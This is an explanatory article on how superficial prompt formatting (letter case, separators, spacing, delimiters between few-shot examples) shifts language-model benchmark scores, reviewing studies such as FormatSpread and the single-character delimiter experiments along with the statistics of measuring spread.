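# How capital letters, spaces and punctuation in a prompt change what language models do

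## What counts as a superficial change, and why models were expected to ignore it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces an answer, a summary or a piece of code. A prompt's format is its letter case, spaces, line breaks, punctuation and list labels, as distinct from its wording, so the same request can be written in many formats. A model shows format sensitivity when a change of format leaves the meaning intact but changes the model's output or its score on a test. Researchers care about this mainly because people test models to decide what they can do and how far to trust them, and every test question has some format.

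Here is one question in three formats.

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? Answer:

QUESTION: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? ANSWER:

Question:Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
Answer:
```

The second version has its labels in capitals. The third lacks the space after the first colon and has a line break before the second label. Someone who remembers school biology will answer "carbon dioxide" to all three, and would expect the same of a model that has learned this fact. A model that hasn't learned it should get all three wrong. If a model got the first right and the second wrong, it would be hard to tell whether it had learned the fact.

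### From a prompt to a score

Software splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word along with the space before it, so a capital letter or an extra space can change which tokens the model receives. The model uses these tokens to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete.

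How the software picks a token depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4. At temperature 1, the software draws at random in those proportions, so it picks "B" about four times in ten. Lower temperatures make the more probable token even more likely to be picked. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.69 and 0.31. Greedy decoding, the limiting case at zero, always takes the most probable token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift in probability, such as "A" falling from 0.51 to 0.49, changes the answer.

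With random drawing, the same prompt can produce different answers. An experimenter who submits each version of a prompt only once can mistake this variation for sensitivity to format. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used single runs in *Brittlebench*, a study of how small edits to prompts affect test scores, so they treat their estimate of prompt-induced variation as an upper limit.

Many tests use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the question it has to answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built each prompt in the same order: an instruction, the solved examples, then the new question with its answer field empty. All the examples share one format, so even a small choice like the separator (the characters between a label such as "Answer" and its text) is repeated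 throughout the prompt. The delimiter, the character between one example and the next, is repeated too.

Researchers then score the model's behaviour, commonly in one of three ways. Probability scoring treats the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Answer extraction lets the model write a response and uses a fixed rule to find the answer in it. Sclar and colleagues' version standardises capitals and spacing, then checks whether the response begins with the expected answer. A rule like this marks "The answer is carbon dioxide" as wrong because it begins with "The". A model judge is another language model that decides whether a free-form response matches the correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave their judge the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the two answers meant the same.

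The scoring method can greatly change a model's score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* examines why the company's public ranking gave Meta's LLaMA models of early 2023 much lower scores than Meta had published, supposedly on the same benchmark, or standard test. The benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its original code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so a model can be marked correct even when its most probable next token is an unrelated word, such as "Zygote", Hugging Face's invented example. Stanford's HELM evaluation suite required the model to write the letter, so "Zygote" would score nothing. The code behind the ranking compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together.

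LLaMA-65B scored 63.6 per cent by the original method, 63.7 by Stanford's and 48.8 by the ranking's. The smaller Falcon-40B scored higher by the ranking's method, at 52.7. The prompts also differed slightly. Stanford's had an extra space and the label "Question:", while the ranking's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The 15-point gap may therefore partly reflect the prompts, but scoring is the likelier cause, because the original and Stanford prompts also differed and produced nearly the same result.

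Testers cannot always choose probability scoring, because it requires access to a model's token probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that many providers did not release these, including Anthropic for Claude 3.

### Format, paraphrase and meaning

Replacing "take in" with "absorb" in the photosynthesis question is a paraphrase, because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Replacing it with "give off" changes the meaning, so the correct answer becomes oxygen. Neither is a change of format, although the literature often groups paraphrases with format changes under the term "prompt sensitivity". Hua and colleagues, for instance, define the term by paraphrase, but some of their prompts also swap lettered options for numbered ones, so their results cover both.

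Sclar and colleagues defined a superficial change most narrowly. They wrote a small grammar of formats in which two prompts count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same labels, word for word. Separators, spacing, the numbering of options and the case of the labels may vary, but labels can't be replaced with synonyms and the text of the question must stay the same. If the options change from letters to numerals, the instruction changes to match.

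Romanou and colleagues apply a looser test, in which an edit preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. A model judge checked samples of every kind of edit, and three expert annotators checked the riskiest kinds, such as typos and words run together. Of the judged cases, 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. But a prompt full of misspellings also passes this test, as does one that opens with an emotional appeal. Their headline result, a fall in average performance of up to about 21 per cent, covers all these kinds of edit, so it doesn't measure the effect of formatting alone.

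*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a catalogue of 68 small text edits with software to apply them one at a time. Tran measured how often a judge model rated the meaning as unchanged after an edit. The rate was 100 per cent for layout edits, conventions such as curly or straight quotation marks, and padding at the ends of the prompt. It was 74 per cent for word-level noise and 15 per cent for a control group of edits that did change the content. This is the order one would hope for, but Tran used only six source texts, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

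Some formatting changes alter meaning. "They sent us troops" and "They sent US troops" differ only in two capital letters but describe different events. One of the MMLU prompts that Hugging Face reproduced introduces questions about "us foreign policy" and, a few lines later, includes an answer option about the US dollar. Readers can tell from context that "us" means the United States there, but a rule that treats any two texts as equivalent if they match in lower case would still wrongly equate the two sentences about troops.

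Capitals also work as emphasis. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the words containing the answer in capitals, or in alternating capitals and small letters, and left the rest of the text in lower case. They then measured how much attention (the internal weight a model gives to each part of its input) those words received. Attention shifted towards the oddly cased words in every text model they tested that answers without first writing out its reasoning. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The effect was weaker in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. People also notice capitals, so a model that responds to a single word in capitals is arguably reading the sentence correctly. Putting every label in capitals, as in the photosynthesis example, is a fairer test of whether a model ignores superficial changes, because it doesn't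 emphasise any part of the question.

In the programming language Python, spaces at the start of a line are part of the instruction.

```
for price in basket:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

This program prints the total once, at the end. Indenting the last line by four spaces makes it print a running total after every item. A model that described both programs the same way would be wrong, so tests of format sensitivity on code have to leave such spaces alone. Changing punctuation can also change meaning. Tran points out that dropping apostrophes turns "it's" into "its".

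### The assumption

Outside those cases, researchers assumed that a result obtained with one format holds for every prompt with the same meaning. Few argued for this assumption, which showed mostly in what their papers left out. According to Sclar and colleagues, papers rarely reported or discussed their prompt templates, because researchers thought the differences between templates were insignificant compared with those between models or test items. Researchers also had a practical reason to use a single format, since running a whole benchmark in ten formats costs ten times as much.

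It was reasonable to expect models to ignore such differences. People read past them without effort, and a system that handles language well might do the same. Developers had also trained models to be flexible. After its first round of training, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses. Hua and colleagues point out that the collections used for this, such as FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions, present their tasks through many different templates, and they call the reports of high sensitivity counterintuitive for that reason. The argument is weaker for format than for paraphrase, because the templates vary mainly in their wording, and practice with many wordings does not necessarily teach a model to ignore a missing space.

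A third reason to expect models to ignore format was scale. Romanou and colleagues describe a common belief that larger models with broader training will stop responding to format. They conclude that the belief is wrong because two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, lose accuracy much as smaller ones do. However, their separate results for format fit the belief better. Under the worst padding of the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 0.8. The commercial models lost more, 6.5 and 9.3 points, to word-level edits, which include extra spaces but also typos and deleted words. Size alone does not explain the pattern, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost more to padding than the 4-billion-parameter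 one (16.5 points against 7.2).

Researchers usually need to assume only that a superficial change will barely affect the overall score. Someone who asks a single question needs the stronger assumption that the answer to that question won't change. Tran doubled some of the spaces in school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and found that mean accuracy fell by 0.34 points over 1,172 questions. But in one recorded case, the edit changed a model's answer to "Which of these objects is opaque?" from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Average accuracy can hide such changes because the same edit corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

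The format may affect a model even when its answer stays the same. In a case study in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a model gave the same correct letter whether the label read "Answer" or "ANSWER", but the combinations of input words that contributed to that letter changed in strength and sometimes in direction. This is only one example, and a user who saw only the letter would notice no difference, but it suggests that some stable answers are less secure than they look.

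### Warnings from 2023

In June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan wrote on Twitter that he and a colleague had seen an internal model's MMLU score rise by 6 to 10 points, from somewhere in the 40s, when they labelled the options "(A)" instead of "A". Sclar and colleagues rightly cite the post as anecdotal evidence, since it does not name the model or give the scoring method. But the gain is large for a model that started only 15 to 25 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-option exam. Aghajanyan concluded that a proper evaluation must average over all the prompts that describe a task.

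Four months later another developer, Anthropic, gave a similar account in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Changing the option labels from (A) to (1) or [A], or adding an extra space between the label and the answer, could shift MMLU accuracy by about 5 per cent. Anthropic did not say which models it had tested, or whether the 5 per cent meant percentage points.

The same document also gives evidence against the argument from training, because it describes training that made a model more dependent on a format. Anthropic had trained its Claude models of the time to follow a particular text layout, with markers for the human's and the assistant's turns, and Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic responses outside that layout. Stanford's HELM had to prompt every company's models the same way, so it did not use the layout, and Anthropic considered the results for Claude misleading.

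## Fifty-three tasks, each tested in many formats

Aghajanyan and Anthropic had each described a few formatting changes to a single benchmark, without naming the models. In the same year, Sclar and colleagues tested named models on 53 tasks, using many formats for each. They called their method FormatSpread and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It combines their grammar of equivalent formats with a search that estimates a model's highest and lowest scores across them. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes FormatSpread as the measure that isolates spurious formatting, while other measures test typing errors or paraphrases.

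The study covered LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its results show how format could affect models from 2023, but they are not a reliable guide to the size of the effects in current models.

The tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and 34 asked the model to classify a text, for example by the kind of stereotype in a short passage. Sclar and colleagues chose tasks with at least 1,000 items, short inputs and no more than 20 possible answers. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so that only the format varied. They dropped any task on which LLaMA-2-7B scored zero when given one solved example. That is sensible if the model can't do the task, but the model may also score zero because of the particular format used,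 so this rule could have removed some of the tasks most sensitive to format.

### Building a format

The basic unit of the grammar is a field, which consists of a label, a separator and a place for text. Here is how two fields combine into a format.

```
passage                                     a label
PASSAGE                                     the label in capitals
PASSAGE:                                    plus a separator (colon, space)
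PASSAGE: {passage}                          plus the text
PASSAGE: {passage} || ANSWER: {answer}      joined to a second field
```

A field is written f(d) s {text}, where d is the label, f sets its letter case and s is the separator. The grammar allows four options for f: no change, initial capitals, all capitals and all lower case. The characters that join the two fields, here a pair of vertical bars with spaces, can also vary.

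Formatting a list involves more choices. To label the first option, the grammar combines a word such as "CHOICE", a space, and the number 1 written as "A", "a", "I" or another numeral. The numeral is put in brackets or followed by a full stop. Adding a separator and the option's text gives "CHOICE (A): fox". Six kinds of numeral and six kinds of wrapper make 36 styles, not counting the choice of separator. Even a two-field format without a list has several hundred versions, since there are roughly fifteen separators and about as many ways to join fields.

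Sclar and colleagues excluded some of the odder combinations. For example, a separator can't be empty, and it can't contain a line break if the fields are meant to share a line. They describe the remaining formats as ones an ordinary user might plausibly choose, which is generous. The separators include a double and a triple colon, and one way of joining fields is to write "sep" in angle brackets between them. Some formats also put a semicolon straight after the full stop that ends a passage. When they inspected a sample by hand, they found such unusual combinations in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, and they report high spreads both with and without them. Still, the grammar doesn't distinguish between formats people would often type and ones they rarely would.

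### Searching for the best and the worst

Once a set of formats exists, the definitions are simple. The performance interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, and the spread is its length:

spread = max m(p, D) − min m(p, D)

Here p ranges over the formats, D is the set of test items and m is the score, which is accuracy in most of the study. If three formats score 61, 66 and 70 per cent, the interval is 61 to 70 and the spread is 9 points.

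Finding the interval by testing 320 formats on every item of a 2,500-item task would require 800,000 answers from a model. Most of those answers would be unnecessary, because formats with middling scores affect neither end of the interval. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler deciding which arm to pull next in a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is an arm, and pulling it means scoring the model on a small batch of items it hasn't yet seen in that format.

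FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to choose which format to test next. For each format it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each accuracy from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers determine the curve, and its average is the first divided by their sum. To centre the starting curve on x, the accuracy of the task's original format, FormatSpread sets the second number to 5 and the first to 5x/(1 − x), or to 1.1 if that is larger.

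Suppose the original format scores 75 per cent. Every format then starts at Beta(15, 5), with an average of 15/20. The search tries one format on 20 items, and the model gets 12 right and 8 wrong. The algorithm adds the successes to the first number and the failures to the second, which gives Beta(27, 13). The average falls to 27/40, or 67.5 per cent, and the curve narrows because there is more evidence.

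In each round, the algorithm draws one random value from every format's curve and tests the format with the highest draw. A format that has done badly on many items rarely produces the highest draw, so it gets few further tests. A format with little evidence still has a wide curve, so it has a reasonable chance of being tested. After half the budget, the algorithm looks for the worst format by testing the one with the lowest draw in each round. It keeps the counts from the first half, so it starts this search with some evidence about the weak formats.

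Naive sampling divides the budget equally among the formats. With 51,200 answers and 320 formats, each format is tested on 160 items. If a format's true accuracy is 70 per cent, its score on 160 items has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so luck often determines which of the 320 formats appears to be best. A third method, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), adds a bonus to the score of any format that has had few tests, then tests the format with the highest total.

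At that budget, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread on average over 31 tasks, naive sampling within 4 and UCB within 11. Before comparing the methods, Sclar and colleagues rescored each method's chosen formats on all the data, so a lucky run during the search could not inflate the result. UCB may have done worst because its bonus is so large. By the published formula, a format already tested on 100 items still gets a bonus of about 53 points in round 1,000, far more than most formats differ by. That would stop UCB from concentrating on the leading formats, although it doesn't explain why UCB did worse than naive sampling, which splits the budget equally.

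### How far the scores moved

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and numbers of solved examples in the prompt. A fifth of tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 in every Falcon setting. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

Sclar and colleagues then ran the search over 320 formats on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B, the two models that cost most to run, with up to 40,000 answers per task. GPT-3.5 cost less than 10 dollars per task on average. They ran LLaMA-2-70B with one solved example and compressed it to 4 bits per weight.

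| Model | Scoring | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Probability scoring | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer extraction | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

The scoring differs because OpenAI did not give access to all of GPT-3.5's token probabilities. This probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spreads, since on the open models answer extraction gave larger spreads than probability scoring. Hua and colleagues later asked how much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from the scoring rule.

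The two largest spreads come from the same task, in which each item has a title, four sentences and two choices. GPT-3.5 scored 97 per cent in its best format and 41 in its worst. LLaMA-2-70B scored 92 and 4. Guessing would get about half right, so a model that scores 4 per cent is picking the wrong choice almost every time. It can apparently tell the two choices apart, and the format affects which one it picks. A tester who saw only the worst format would misjudge what the model can distinguish.

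On the stereotype task, LLaMA-2-70B scored from 4 to 84 per cent depending on the format, while GPT-3.5 stayed between 80 and 85. A narrow range is reassuring only if the scores are high. On one task with five options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 21 per cent in both its best and its worst format. Its range was narrow because it could hardly do the task in any format; guessing would score about 20 per cent.

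Two common remedies, more examples and instruction tuning, did not remove the effect. With five solved examples instead of one, a quarter of tasks still had a spread of at least 31 points for LLaMA-2-70B, and the largest spread was 84.1 points. Falcon-7B remained sensitive after instruction tuning. This is evidence against the idea that training on many templates solves the problem, but it comes from only one pair of small models.

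Prompt length did not predict the spread either. Under probability scoring, the correlation between a task's average prompt length and its spread was −0.02.

Sclar and colleagues also tested tasks without a fixed set of answers. Spreads were still high on ten tasks that require a short answer, such as adding numbers or giving the second letter of a word. On 17 tasks that require a sentence, such as continuing a story, they compared LLaMA-2-7B's text with a reference using two automatic measures that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L counts overlapping words, and BERTScore uses another model to compare meaning. With five solved examples, a quarter of these tasks had a spread of at least 0.098 by ROUGE-L and 0.09 by BERTScore. The results on sentence tasks are weaker evidence, because a good sentence can score low if it differs from the reference.

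### Why no format is good in itself

No format is consistently better than the others, so prompt writers can't rely on finding one good format and using it everywhere. The table shows this through the effects of single changes. It gives accuracy by probability scoring, from a part of the study that worked mainly with LLaMA-2-7B.

| Task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| task904 | Remove the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
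| task317 | Add a space after a double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| task322 | Change the labels from capitals to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| task279 | Change the labels from initial capitals to all capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

Removing a space raised accuracy by 20 points on one task, and adding a space raised it by 56 points on another. Capitals gave lower accuracy than lower case on task322, but higher accuracy than initial capitals on task279. Even on a single task, the same change can raise or lower accuracy depending on how answers are scored. On the stereotype task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent under probability scoring, but lowered it from 61.2 to 33.2 per cent under answer extraction.

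Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the effects were large. When they sampled 30 single changes at random on each of the 53 tasks, only 11 per cent of the changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more under probability scoring, and 24 per cent under answer extraction. Most small changes had small effects, so a tester who tries two or three could easily conclude that format doesn't matter.

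To see whether any one formatting feature predicted accuracy, the researchers scored LLaMA-2-7B in 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks, using 250 items per format. They then grouped the formats by one feature at a time. They counted two options for a feature, such as two separators, as weakly different if the middle half of the scores for one lay entirely above the middle half for the other. At least two separators differed in this way on 43 per cent of tasks, and at least two styles of list numeral did on 45 per cent. Letter case made a weak difference on 3 per cent of tasks, and the brackets around list numbers on none. A stricter test required nearly the whole range of scores for one option to lie above nearly the whole range for the other. Separators met it on 22 per cent of tasks, numerals on 10 per cent and letter case on none.

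This is consistent with the 10-point gain from lower-casing the labels on task322. Suppose capitals raise the score by 10 points when a colon follows the label and lower it by 10 points when a dash does. Changing the case then has a large effect, but someone who knows only the case can't predict the score. The result for letter case fits this pattern, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others.

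A related test used chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. If each change raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount, and gains were as common as losses, scores would rise twice or fall twice in about half the chains. If the three scores were unrelated, this would happen in a third of chains, because two of the six possible orders of three numbers are rising or falling. Sclar and colleagues found that it happened in 32.4 per cent of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 per cent for the others, over 24 tasks with 300 chains each. They concluded that a search cannot find the best format by improving one step at a time, which is why FormatSpread treats each format as a separate arm. The conclusion about the search is sound, but the result is weaker evidence about the models, because each format was scored on 250 items. When two formats differ by only a point or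 two, sampling noise can determine their order and push the figure towards a third.

Good formats also transferred poorly from one model to another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 56 per cent between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, it was only 61 per cent.

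Changing the format can reverse which of two models scores higher, which matters more for ranking models than the size of the spreads. Sclar and colleagues considered cases where one model led another by at least 2 points when both were given the same format. They estimated the probability that the other model would lead by at least 2 points if both were given a different format. It was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

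A standard significance test would often have failed to reveal the problem. Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on 120 of 1,000 items and the second alone on 80, the first leads by 4 points and the difference is significant. In 76 per cent of the reversals between the two LLaMA models, both results were significant, each in favour of a different model. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the figure was 47 per cent. The test is sound, but it estimates only whether a lead would hold on a new sample of items in the same format, not in a different one.

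A probability of 0.14 also means that most leads of this size did not reverse by as much. These reversals were on single tasks. Rankings based on an average over dozens of tasks should be more stable, because some of the effects of format would cancel.

### The format inside the model

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's format could be identified from the model's internal state. Just before LLaMA-2-7B produces the first token of its answer, its last layer holds 4,096 numbers that represent the prompt. The researchers recorded these numbers for 1,000 items in each of ten formats. They reduced each record to 100 principal components, the main dimensions along which the records varied, and trained a small classifier to identify the format from them. On all 31 tasks, the classifier was right for at least 98 per cent of held-out items, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

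So the model keeps information about the format as it reads. This is not a fault in itself, because a model needs that information to continue a text in the same style. But scores also tended to vary more between formats on tasks where the formats were easier to tell apart inside the model. When the classifier had only the top two components, its accuracy on a task correlated with the spread on that task at 0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five. Squaring these figures shows that about 18 and 31 per cent of the variation in spread goes with separability. The paper calls the correlation moderate where it reports the result and high in its discussion, but "moderate" is more accurate.

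### How much of a spread is noise

Spread became popular partly because it is easy to understand, but because it is a range, it can only stay the same or grow as testers add formats. In Sclar and colleagues' data, going from 10 to 20 formats would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. Comparing LLaMA-2-70B's median of 17.1 points over 320 formats with the median of 7.5 over ten formats therefore doesn't show that the larger model is twice as sensitive.

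Sampling noise also widens the range. Imagine ten formats in which a model's true accuracy is exactly 70 per cent, so that the format has no effect. A tester scores each one on a separate random sample of 250 items. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 250) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points. Among ten such scores, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.08 standard deviations on average. The expected spread is therefore about 9 points, from noise alone. With 1,000 items per format it is about 4.5 points. If the tester used 320 formats with 1,000 items each, it would rise again to about 8.

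The real noise was lower, because Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format. A question that the model gets right in all ten formats raises every score equally, so only questions on which formats disagree add to the spread. If any two formats disagree on 10 per cent of 1,000 questions, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, the expected spread from noise is about 2 points. With 250 questions, it is a little over 4.

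Judging by these figures, the median spread of 7.5 points over ten formats is probably more than noise, though chance will have inflated it somewhat. Spreads of 15 points are well above what noise would produce, and noise can't explain a gap of 76. But a spread of 4 points over ten formats, measured on a few hundred items, could be noise alone.

The spread also depends only on the best and worst formats. Nine formats might score 70 per cent and the tenth 50, or the ten might be spaced evenly between 50 and 70. The spread is 20 points either way, but in the first case a user who picks a format at random will usually lose nothing. To describe the formats in between, Sclar and colleagues also computed the standard deviation of accuracy over 500 formats for LLaMA-2-7B. The median over 30 tasks was about 4 points, which they consider high. However, they scored each format on only 250 items, and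 with that few, noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points at 70 per cent accuracy. If it did, the formats themselves would account for only about 2.8 points, because the squares of the standard deviations add up. The true figure is higher because the formats were tested on shared items, which reduces the noise.

A later paper, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), tests four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks in five prompt layouts. It also defines sensitivity as the range of accuracy across layouts, but adds bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by randomly redrawing the test items many times and recalculating the range each time. The intervals show how much the range depends on the particular test items. They do not remove the upward bias that comes from comparing the luckiest layout with the unluckiest.

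An alternative is to compare every pair of formats on every question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does this with PSS, a score that Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024. PSS takes the average difference in correctness over all pairs of prompts for each question, then averages over the questions. If a model answers a question correctly with five of ten prompts, the results differ in 25 of the 45 pairs and the question scores 0.56. If it answers correctly with nine, the results differ in nine pairs and the question scores 0.2. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes this average more precise without pushing it upwards, whereas a range tends to grow as prompts are added.

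PSS can also detect changes that leave overall accuracy the same. On a test of 100 questions, a model might get the first 70 right with one format and the last 70 right with another. The spread is zero, but the answers differ on 60 questions, so PSS is 0.6. PSS is therefore more useful to someone who asks a single question, although it also counts differences caused by random sampling.

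## One character between the examples

Sclar and colleagues varied separators, letter case and list styles. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, changed only the delimiter, the character between the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 delimiters: a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With a hash sign, the end of one solved example and the start of the next question look roughly like this:

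```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:B#Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Su and colleagues put the examples and the question into a single user message, as someone typing into a chat window might. They tested instruction-tuned models from 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Google's Gemma-2-9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4o was tested only on MMLU. They used probability scoring for the open models and answer extraction for GPT-4o, with a rule that matches a letter at the start of the reply or after a phrase such as "the answer is".

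| Model | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

Su and colleagues report a 23.5-point spread for Qwen on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score, 40.1 with the dollar sign, which makes the spread 25.0 points. Chance can't explain spreads this large, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and sampling noise alone would produce a spread of less than 2 points over 30 delimiters.

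GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@", 48.9 with a colon and 33.0 with a question mark. Without the question mark and the colon, its spread would fall from 45.6 points to 17.6, close to those of the Llama models, because it scored at least 61.0 with each of the other 28 delimiters. Some of the loss may come from replies that the extraction rule could not parse.

The question mark was Gemma's worst delimiter on all three benchmarks, and the worst for both Llama models on CommonsenseQA. It comes straight after the answer, so the solved examples end in "B?", which looks like doubt. That might make a person hesitate, so the question mark is a poor example of a change that preserves meaning. Even without the question mark, Gemma's MMLU spread would be 25.4 points.

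### Whether the effect is pervasive

Su and colleagues call the sensitivity pervasive. That is fair for MMLU, where the sensitivity appeared in every model and across subjects from history to science. The results on the other two benchmarks are much more uneven.

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's spread of 1.8 points is 21 of 1,172 questions. Chance would produce a spread about that large if any two delimiters gave different results on 5 per cent of the questions. Gemma's spread of 10.5 points comes mostly from the line break, which scored 69.7, while the other 29 delimiters scored between 59.2 and 61.8. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma's spread would fall from 16.4 points to 2.4 without the question mark. Apart from that one delimiter, only the two Llama models varied widely on that benchmark.

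The scoring method may partly explain the small effects on ARC-Challenge. Su and colleagues used the software behind Hugging Face's ranking. In its standard ARC task, the prompt has no lettered options, and the software compares the probabilities of whole answers. In its MMLU and CommonsenseQA tasks, it compares the probabilities of letters. A delimiter that disturbs the choice of a letter might therefore matter less on ARC.

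*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that the effect is "pervasive". In its preliminary tests, it made no notable difference whether commas, semicolons or vertical bars separated the items of a list. This doesn't conflict with the other result, which was about the character between solved examples, but together the two suggest that the effect depends on where the character appears.

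The largest difference was between a space and a line break on Banking77, a task in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into categories. Su and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "class_00", so the model could learn what a label meant only from the solved examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on which delimiter separated the examples. Models remained sensitive to the delimiter as the number of examples rose from two to ten. Part of the gap may arise because spaces also separate the words inside each message, so a space does not clearly mark where one example ends.

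### Putting any model first

A tester can put any model in the lead by changing the delimiter, as Su and colleagues claim, but only if different models may have different delimiters. When the three smaller open models all get the same one, Qwen has the highest MMLU score with 25 of the 30 delimiters, Gemma has it with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never does.

A tester could make Llama score highest by separating its examples with line breaks (52.0), Qwen's with dollar signs (40.1) and Gemma's with question marks (30.8). Qwen with exclamation marks (65.0) can also beat Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger, with closing brackets (64.2). Few people would do this on purpose, but a developer who compares a new model's score with a rival's published one may unknowingly be comparing results from two different formats.

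The choice of delimiter can change whether Qwen or Gemma scores higher. Qwen leads by 4.9 points when both use exclamation marks, but Gemma leads by 7.7 when both use hash signs.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found similar reversals on questions about pictures. They tested seven models with the same 48 formats, which differed in the style of the option labels, the punctuation around them and the characters between options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for, say, the first option could not distort the results. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV rose from second-last to first between two formats, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points. On two of the five benchmarks, though, the same model stayed on top.

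### Whether larger models are less sensitive

Su and colleagues conclude that the 70-billion-parameter Llama is no less sensitive than the 8-billion-parameter one, but their results are mixed. Rosenthal and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared models of different sizes on V*Bench, a picture benchmark.

| Benchmark | Smaller model | Spread | Larger model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
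| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | Llama-3.1-70B | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | Llama-3.1-70B | 40.0 |
| V*Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.7 |
| V*Bench | Gemma-3-4B | 3.9 | Gemma-3-27B | 5.9 |
| V*Bench | GPT-5.2-nano | 4.2 | GPT-5.2-mini | 4.2 |

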